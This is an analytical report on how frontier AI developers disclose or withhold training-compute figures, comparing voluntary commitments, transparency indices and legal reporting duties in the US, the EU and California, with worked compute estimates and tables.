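The OECD's total of 31 participants is a poor measure of reporting by advanced AI developers, because any organization that develops or uses AI can report. The participants include a preparatory school in South Korea and RATP, the Paris transport operator. Epoch AI's database of AI models provides a better denominator. By mid-2025 the research organization had identified 12 developers with at least one model above 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and apparently Google, 25 per cent of the 12, were among the OECD's participants. The other nine were Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI, Inflection and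 Aramco.

The Arms Trade Treaty allows restricted reports, but the OECD publishes every report under its scheme in full. It tells organizations to leave out anything confidential or proprietary, so no official body receives that information. The OECD does not verify the reports and makes organizations solely responsible for their accuracy.

### What the transparency index found about compute

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use by customers. Two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies and agreed in 89 per cent of cases. They then discussed their disagreements and sent the companies draft scores. The companies' replies raised the average score by almost 10 points.

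The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of the fall could come from changes to the index itself. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, whose low scores pulled the average down.

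Individual cases are better evidence that companies have become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model. In 2025 it gave no figure, though it had become one of the most open companies overall.

Nine of the indicators concern compute. A developer meets them by disclosing the compute used for the final training run and for the whole project (experiments included), the length of the run, the hardware and the company that provided it, the energy and water used, the carbon emissions, and how it divides compute among its teams.

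| Company | Compute indicators met |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 of 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 of 9 |
| AI21 Labs, Meta | 2 of 9 |
| Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI | 1 of 9 |
| Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI | 0 of 9 |

The average is 26 per cent. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned their only point by naming their hardware provider, which reveals little when a company uses its own data centres.

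A developer can earn full marks without publishing a number. If it rents its hardware and doesn't know how much energy it used, the index awards the point if the developer says so and names the company that does know. The index generally also awards the point when a contract forbids disclosure, provided the developer is clear about the contract. These answers resemble marked redactions in an arms report, since readers know what is missing and whom to ask. Because the index scores whether a company disclosed something, a wrong figure could earn the same point as a correct one.

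#### Coverage

Only IBM and Writer, 15 per cent of the scored companies, disclosed the compute used in their final training runs, which is the figure that matters most for a reporting threshold. They account for a much smaller share of the scored companies' compute. IBM says it spent about $2 million on the final pre-training run of a model with 8 billion parameters, and Writer says it spent about $6 million on compute.

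A rough upper limit on coverage is possible using Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which contains neither company's model. Suppose, generously, that each of the two used the full 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10^26. Comparing the two disclosed runs with those two models alone gives:

coverage ≤ (2 × 10^25) / (2 × 10^25 + 4.6 × 10^26 + 1.5 × 10^26) ≈ 3%

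Even if both estimates were double the true figures, the limit would be only about 6 per cent. The real coverage is lower, because the calculation leaves out OpenAI, Google and all the other companies in the index.

Reports from about a third of states can cover 90 per cent of the arms trade. The 15 per cent of AI companies that publish compute figures account for at most a few per cent of all compute. Persuading more small developers to publish would raise participation but leave coverage almost unchanged.

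### The 2023 promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, none of which was to publish training compute. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models can do.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company and agreed in 76 per cent of cases. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague about, for example, what counts as "protecting children".

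The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple scored 13, but it signed only in July 2024 and so had five months to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. This caveat matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score for weight security was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company could protect its weights well and have good reason to say little about how. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had met each of the three security indicators, so the rest could probably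 reveal more without helping thieves. Their argument is persuasive for general statements, such as whether a company has a programme against insider threats, but less so for technical details.

High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92 per cent on the commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but many earned the points because they made no models that produce either. The average was 84 per cent among the eight companies that did.

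Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. These agreements are the closest voluntary equivalent of a restricted report, since the public knows they exist but doesn't see everything the government learns.

All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities. They would probably have done so without any commitment, because capabilities attract customers. The study cannot show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior, since it has no evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

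### When developers stopped publishing compute figures

OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's training compute, size and hardware, citing competition and safety. That October, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University warned in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies in the field were becoming less transparent.

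Some other developers still disclosed their training compute. Inflection published a figure of about 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model later in 2023, and several companies gave the transparency index their compute for the first time in 2024. But the leading laboratories did not resume publishing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that developers have not directly reported training compute for recent American models. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the length of training. Without these, outsiders can't use the 6 × N × D formula.

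Of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it marks only Inflection-2's compute as directly reported. It could calculate the compute of another seven, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. About a quarter of the models therefore had either a published total or figures from which to calculate one.

The true share of models this size with published details may be lower, because those details make a model easier to identify. Epoch AI found 22 more models that might have exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If all its other judgements were right, between 33 and 55 models exceeded the threshold. An outsider checking whether every large training run had been reported would therefore not know how many reports to expect.

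### How Epoch AI estimates the rest

When a developer withholds the model's size, Epoch AI looks for information about the hardware. The calculation is:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed of each chip × utilization

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Epoch AI used hardware and training time to estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

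#### A worked estimate from cost

Epoch AI had less information about Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comments from Anthropic suggested that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. A training cost can replace the first two quantities in the formula because it shows roughly how much chip time the developer could have bought.

The following inputs are illustrative and are not Epoch AI's own. Suppose the cost was $30 million, an hour on one chip cost $2, each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilization was 40 per cent. The money would buy:

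$30 million / $2 = 15 million chip-hours = 5.4 × 10^10 chip-seconds

The training compute would then be:

5.4 × 10^10 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's published estimate is 3.4 × 10^25, with a roughly ninefold range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Much of this uncertainty comes from Anthropic's wording, since "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $60 million, which alone changes the result threefold. The price of chip time and how fully the chips were used are also uncertain.

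The range is still narrow enough to be useful. It runs from just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 to the revoked US order's threshold of 10^26, so the model probably exceeded the EU threshold but not the US one.

#### Estimates from test scores

If there is no usable information about a model's size, hardware or cost, Epoch AI estimates its training compute from its test scores. For each standard test, it uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each test and takes the median.

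Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama-3 405B, which actually used 3.8 × 10^25, and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on the Qwen estimate would have wrongly placed that model above the EU's threshold.

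Estimating training compute from benchmark scores works poorly for newer models. Because algorithms keep improving, a curve fitted to old models overestimates the compute of new ones. The method also can't handle reasoning models, because they use extra compute while answering a question and their scores no longer depend on training in the same way. Epoch AI gives no figure for 8 of the 33 models it covers, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It judges only that they probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, given their abilities and their developers' hardware.

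As of October 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of the training compute for any closed frontier model released that year. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated past trends to project about 30 such models by the start of 2027. So the number of very large training runs is probably growing while outside estimates are becoming harder to make.

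### Why developers withhold compute figures

Companies seldom explain a particular blank, so much of what follows is inference, by Wan and colleagues or from the companies' behaviour.

#### Trade secrets

Compute figures can help a competitor. One that knows a model's total compute, C, and has a good idea of its number of parameters can calculate the amount of training text by rearranging the usual formula:

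D = C / (6 × N)

For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a published total of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP would reveal that the developer had trained it on 20 trillion tokens. A rival could also compare the total with the model's abilities to learn how efficient the developer's methods were.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in hardware may regard compute as a core competitive advantage, which would explain why the largest developers are the most secretive about it. IBM and Writer have published their compute figures and stayed in business, but their training runs were much smaller, so they had less to reveal.

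#### Litigation

Copyright holders have sued several developers for training on their work, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A list of training sources could give claimants evidence, so litigation is a good explanation for why developers don't disclose their data. It is a much weaker explanation for why they don't disclose compute, because a total in FLOP doesn't show which books a model was trained on.

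#### Security against theft

A developer has good reason to hide where its weights are stored and where its defences are weak, but disclosing the total number of operations used in training would not help a thief find either.

The companies' own disclosures also weaken the security argument. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information. Yet both are among the eight companies that described their protections against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the index's point. Anthropic earned no points on compute, and Google earned only one, for naming its compute provider.

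A better security argument concerns foreign governments. A rival state could use a compute figure to estimate how much hardware it needs to build a similar model. But a commercial competitor would like to know the same thing. When a company says that such a figure is sensitive, outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting the country, its own market position, or both. OpenAI's explanation for its silence on GPT-4 combined the two concerns.

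The security claim can be checked against what the same companies say elsewhere, a method the Stimson Center used with restricted arms reports. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 rely partly on public statements by xAI and its head, Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". These remarks were enough for rough estimates. A rough figure would be almost as useful as an exact one to a government planning how many chips to buy, so security is a weak reason to withhold only the exact figure.

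#### Little reward for openness

The index's five Frontier Model Forum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice scored slightly higher than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

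Customers may not care about compute. In the disclosure models discussed earlier, sellers that withhold information lose sales because buyers suspect low quality. But customers can try an AI model before choosing it, and knowing how many operations were used to train it tells them little more. A developer that withholds the figure therefore loses few sales, even if everyone notices. Together with the value of compute figures to competitors, this seems the most convincing reason developers omit them. It also suggests that customer demand will not lead developers to disclose them.

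### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

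The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not hack other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
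- appoint an independent committee of its board of directors to "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors.

The reports therefore go to a part of the company. A board committee may be independent of the managers, but its members still have a duty to the company. None of the four promises mentions training compute or a report to the government or the public. In contrast, even a restricted arms report goes to other governments, which have their own reasons to read it critically.

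The 2023 commitments already included outside testing of models. The accord adds an outside assessment of whether a company's own controls work. The value of this assessment will depend on who the auditors are and what they are allowed to see. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help decide how they are assessed.

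A company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but outsiders can apply moral pressure only if they know about the failure. The 2023 commitments included public reporting, which gave Wang and colleagues material to score. Researchers repeating their study on the accord might have little to assess unless companies chose to publish their auditors' findings.

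Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work. An executive order issued the same day gave agencies 60 days, until late November, to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

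## Legal duties to report on large AI models, and what they exempt

A company that breaks the White House accord faces no legal penalty, but the European Union and California can already fine AI developers that fail to report what the law requires. Some of these laws require developers to record how much training compute they used. Others use training compute only to decide which developers the law covers, and require information about something else, such as safety tests. Every developer could obey a law of the second kind without disclosing any compute figures outside the company.

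### The US order of 2023 and the Commerce rule

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing, or planning to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (large general models that could pose a serious security risk) had to describe their training work, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

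The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the department argued that military suppliers would need advanced models, so the government had to know how many companies were building them. The government also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, whether an enemy could sabotage them, and whether hostile groups could use them to develop weapons. It therefore cited national security as a reason to collect information, whereas governments cite it under the Arms Trade Treaty when they withhold information.

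On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. That September, it proposed a rule that would have required regular reports.

#### How quarterly reporting would have worked

A company, or any other person or body in the United States, would have had to notify BIS if it was doing either of two things or planned to within six months:

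- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines.

A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the speed assumed in the earlier estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At its theoretical maximum, it would reach the threshold for a training run in:

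10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

At 40 per cent utilization this becomes 29 days. A developer could avoid the cluster duty by using half as many chips, but a run above 10^26 would then take about two months, and the developer would still have to report the run.

Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. The questions had to cover the order's topics, and BIS could add others. The rule required BIS to ask about a cluster's total computing power but not about a model's exact training compute, so BIS would have known only that a run exceeded 10^26 unless it asked for the figure.

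The rule also included a nil return. For seven quarters after a company reported, if it had no large training run or new cluster in a quarter, it had to confirm that to BIS. BIS could then tell a company that had stopped large training runs from one that had stopped reporting. The nil return would not have exposed a company that had never reported.

BIS estimated that between 0 and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all reporting together would take 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. A lack of staff is a believable reason for Bhutan not to report, but it would have been a weak one for any of these companies.

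The proposed rule contained no exemption for defence or classified work. An exemption was less necessary because BIS would have kept every answer confidential. The Defense Production Act forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. Every report would have been "restricted", in the terms used for arms transfers, so the government could have built a nearly complete record without the public seeing any of it.

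The rule set no penalty of its own, but under the act, anyone who wilfully refuses to provide information commits a crime and risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford a run of 10^26 operations, though the risk of prison may matter to its executives.

#### After the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had stopped taking comments on the proposed rule in October 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final version. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but the power to require them comes from the Defense Production Act, so a president could order a new survey as long as Congress keeps that part of the act in force.

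As with the US withdrawal from the arms register, one president's decision was enough to let the companies stop reporting without an exemption.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its duties on providers, whether or not they are based in Europe. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market.

The lower one is 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats it as a sign that a model able to generate language, images or video is "general-purpose", which means it can perform many different tasks. The Commission describes this as the compute typically needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the usual formula, the dataset would be:

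D = 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation. Under an annex to the Act, this must include the computational resources used in training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers do not have to publish the documentation, but must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

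The higher threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain that the law presumes a model above this threshold to have "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk, so it does not depend entirely on companies' notifications.

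According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit these documents through a confidential online channel. An EU notification therefore resembles a restricted arms report, except that it goes to a regulator that can demand more information.

The record has two gaps unrelated to security. First, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. All 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 are old enough to qualify, if their developers offered them in the EU. Second, some open models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the documentation duty, but only if they do not have systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The compute used to train an open model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore go unrecorded.

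#### The military exclusion

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public body or a private company carries out the work. It also preserves the member states' powers over national security. According to *Recital 24*, in the act's preamble, the exclusion is justified because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and international law already governs defence.

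Nobody has to tell the Commission that they are relying on this exclusion, so the Commission has no list of what it leaves out.

The scope of the exclusion depends on the words "exclusively" and "systems". Because of "exclusively", a system with both civilian and military uses stays within the act. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot or a program that analyses satellite images. The duties about training compute apply to models, and the exclusion mentions only systems, so read literally it does not exempt a military model from notification. But a government that wanted to keep such a model secret would have a strong argument based on the separate sentence about its national-security powers.

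The European Commission's summary, *Scope and objectives*, adds uncertainty because it describes exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for military purposes, whereas the article refers to how people sell or use them. For example, a general chatbot that an army runs on its own computers is used only for military purposes but was not designed for them.

A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog argues that national security is also hard to separate from public security, which the act does cover. For example, an intelligence service and a police force might use the same software to look for the same terrorist group. The analysis predicts that the exception will create legal uncertainty, although other laws and a future court ruling might limit its effect.

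#### The Code of Practice

On 10 July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which describes one way for providers to meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

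Declining to sign the Code had less effect than staying out of a voluntary register, because a provider that has not signed must still keep the documentation and notify the Commission of its largest models. The Commission also expects such a provider to report how it intends to comply. xAI did not sign the transparency chapter, which covers documentation. It must still record the compute of its new models, but it has not promised to do so in the way the Code describes.

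#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the act but left these duties and fines in force, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

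The AI Office used its powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong if Borak's report appeared on 26 August.

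Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Neither seems to have focused on training compute.

It is less clear how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. According to Mondaq, requests about general-purpose models under Article 91 of the act are legally binding, and a company can face the full fine for ignoring one. If the August requests relied on Article 91, a company could have been fined for ignoring them despite their title.

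The second set is the best evidence so far about participation in a compulsory AI regime, and it is discouraging. More than 30 companies had apparently ignored a legal duty for a year. But the Commission could not fine them during that year, so the result shows how companies behave when a duty carries no penalty. The companies also had a reason to withhold summaries of their training data, because they risked copyright lawsuits. That risk hardly applies to a confidential compute figure. The Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot estimate their share of the industry's compute.

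The requests do not establish that any company broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organizations objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute. Fines for false information encourage companies to be accurate only if somebody can detect errors, and outside estimates of compute are seldom precise enough for that.

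### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

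A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and publish a framework describing how they manage such risks.

None of these documents has to state the model's training compute. Readers can infer that a model covered by the law used more than 10^26 operations, but not whether it used 1.1 × 10^26 or 5 × 10^27.

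Developers give other information only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risks it has assessed from using its models internally. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public-records law.

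#### Redaction under SB 53

A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those reasons allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

These conditions are stricter than those of the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires neither a reason nor a retained copy. An investigator could later use the retained text to check whether the company's explanation was honest. The exemption is still self-judging, since the developer, a private company, decides whether it applies. SB 53 does not require the developer to ask a government department whether publication would harm national security, or to give anyone the full text when it redacts a document.

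For training compute, though, the redaction clause hardly matters, because the law never requires the figure in the first place.

#### Penalties and results so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be several hundred times California's maximum for a single violation.

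Anyone can check whether a developer has published its framework and transparency reports, but not whether it has filed its confidential reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The data will be anonymized and combined, so outsiders will not be able to calculate a participation rate from it either. An employee who works on the risk of such incidents could tell the attorney general about a missing report, and the law forbids the company from retaliating.

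Other states have their own measures, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) noted that California's law resembled New York's bill, which had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

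New York also requires developers to register from November 2026. This could matter more than the size of the fines, because a regulator with a list of the companies it expects to report can notice when one doesn't. However, a company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold would be missing from the list too.

### Which compute counts

A developer near a threshold needs to know which operations to add up, and the laws give different answers.

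The Commerce rule applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. Its definition of training included later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. But it did not specify whether those stages counted toward the original run's total or as separate runs. SB 53 adds the compute from later training to that of the original run. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, which includes both training and other work done to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training text.

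In a hypothetical project, a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model, 4 × 10^25 to run reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate training text. The developer also uses 5 × 10^25 to train an earlier version that it discards.

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, each stage a separate run | 7 × 10^25 (largest run) | No |
| Commerce rule, stages added together | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
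| SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| AI Act | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All compute used on the project | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |

The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, so this model would exceed it under any of these rules. In the United States, whether the developer had to report the model could have depended on how the word "run" was interpreted.

The method of measurement can also change the result. The Commerce rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, because counting the pair as one would have halved every total. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* compares estimates based on a model's parameters with estimates based on its hardware. It calls for standard methods and notes that complex model designs are harder to measure.

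The two estimates can differ even when everyone is honest. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when they need them. This can raise the work from 6 to about 8 operations per parameter and token. A run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula would then appear as:

8 × 10^25 × (8/6) ≈ 1.07 × 10^26

The hardware performed those extra operations, but they did not make the model more capable. A law could reasonably include or exclude them, as long as it specifies which.

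The treatment of companies that modify someone else's model is also disputed. SB 53 counts a person as a frontier developer only if that person used enough compute to pass the threshold, so a small company that adjusts a very large open model is not covered. Under the EU guidelines, a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification is significant. Both rules spare small companies a lot of paperwork, but a long series of modest modifications by different companies may never be reported.

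### How the laws compare

| | Commerce rule (proposed 2024) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US persons and bodies | Providers that place models on the EU market | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | 10^23 FLOP for documentation, 10^25 for notification | 10^26 operations |
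| Compute figure | Required for clusters; BIS could ask for it for models | Required in the documentation | Not required |
| Recipient | BIS, in confidence | AI Office, in confidence | The public, and a state office in confidence |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison or both, under the Defense Production Act | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
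| Security exemption | None in the text | Exclusively military, defence or national-security systems | Redaction by the developer; exception for conflicting federal contracts |
| Status | Apparently never final | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act is the only one of the three that requires a file to include each model's compute figure, and the only one that excludes military systems entirely. The Commerce rule would have given the US government a record of both military and civilian runs, but companies never had to file reports under it.

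### Three test cases

#### A commercial model later adapted for defence

Suppose a developer trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it to businesses. An army then pays for a further 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training on military documents. In the EU, the developer must notify the original model because it is on the market. The army's version would probably fall under the military exclusion. The record would still account for about 99 per cent of the compute:

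coverage = (2 × 10^26) / (2.02 × 10^26) ≈ 99%

If the army instead paid for 10^26 FLOP of reinforcement learning, coverage would fall to 67 per cent. The exclusion therefore leaves little out of the compute record as long as armies make only small changes to commercial models. It would leave a larger gap in a record of what the models can do, because even a little training on military material could add dangerous skills.

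In California, giving the US Army a substantially modified version of a model would count as releasing it, since the Army is a third party. The developer would have to publish a new transparency report but could redact parts of it. Under the Commerce rule, the developer would have reported the original training run, and BIS could have asked about the military version too.

#### A model trained only for a defence ministry

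If a European ministry trains a model in its own data centre and keeps it there, the AI Act's duties do not apply, even without the military exclusion. The European Commission explains that a public authority can be a provider only if it places a model on the market.

If a contractor trains the model and sells it to the ministry, the sale could count as placing it on the market. The contractor would then have to argue that the exclusion for military "systems" extends to the model, or rely on the government's powers over national security. It would probably succeed, and the record would then omit the whole training run without indicating that anything was missing.

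California's SB 53 has no general exclusion for military models, so a contractor that trained one using more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. But the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore keep information out of the state's record by writing secrecy terms into its contract, without having to claim that national security required them.

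The Commerce rule would have covered this case best. The contractor would have had to notify BIS, which often carries out its industrial surveys for the Defense Department. It is less clear whether the rule would have applied if the Defense Department had trained the model itself.

#### A classified run by a commercial developer

The hardest case is one where a company that also sells ordinary AI products trains a model on secret data for an intelligence agency and never offers that model to anyone else.

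The AI Act would not cover the run if the company never placed the model on the EU market. For an American company working for an American agency, this would be true even without a military exclusion. California officials would already know the company as a frontier developer, but federal secrecy law could stop it from telling them about this run. SB 53 allows redactions made to comply with federal law, and the company has to describe them only as far as secrecy permits, so the description might reveal nothing. A conflicting contract could also remove the duty to publish a report.

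The Commerce rule had no exception for classified runs, but it required companies to email their notifications, which is unsuitable for classified information. A final rule would have needed a secure channel or an exemption.

Even if a training run was exempt from reporting, the separate duty to report clusters could have given officials a clue to it. A cluster with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second and 40 per cent utilization can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its owner declared runs totalling 2 × 10^26, about 1.1 × 10^26 operations would be unexplained, enough for one more run above the threshold. The cluster could also have used those operations to answer customers' questions, so the gap would justify an inquiry but would not prove that a secret run took place.

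### Governments' own AI inventories

US federal agencies also have to publish a yearly inventory of their own AI uses, with a separate entry for each. The rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and civilian agencies can leave out uses that are too sensitive to publish.

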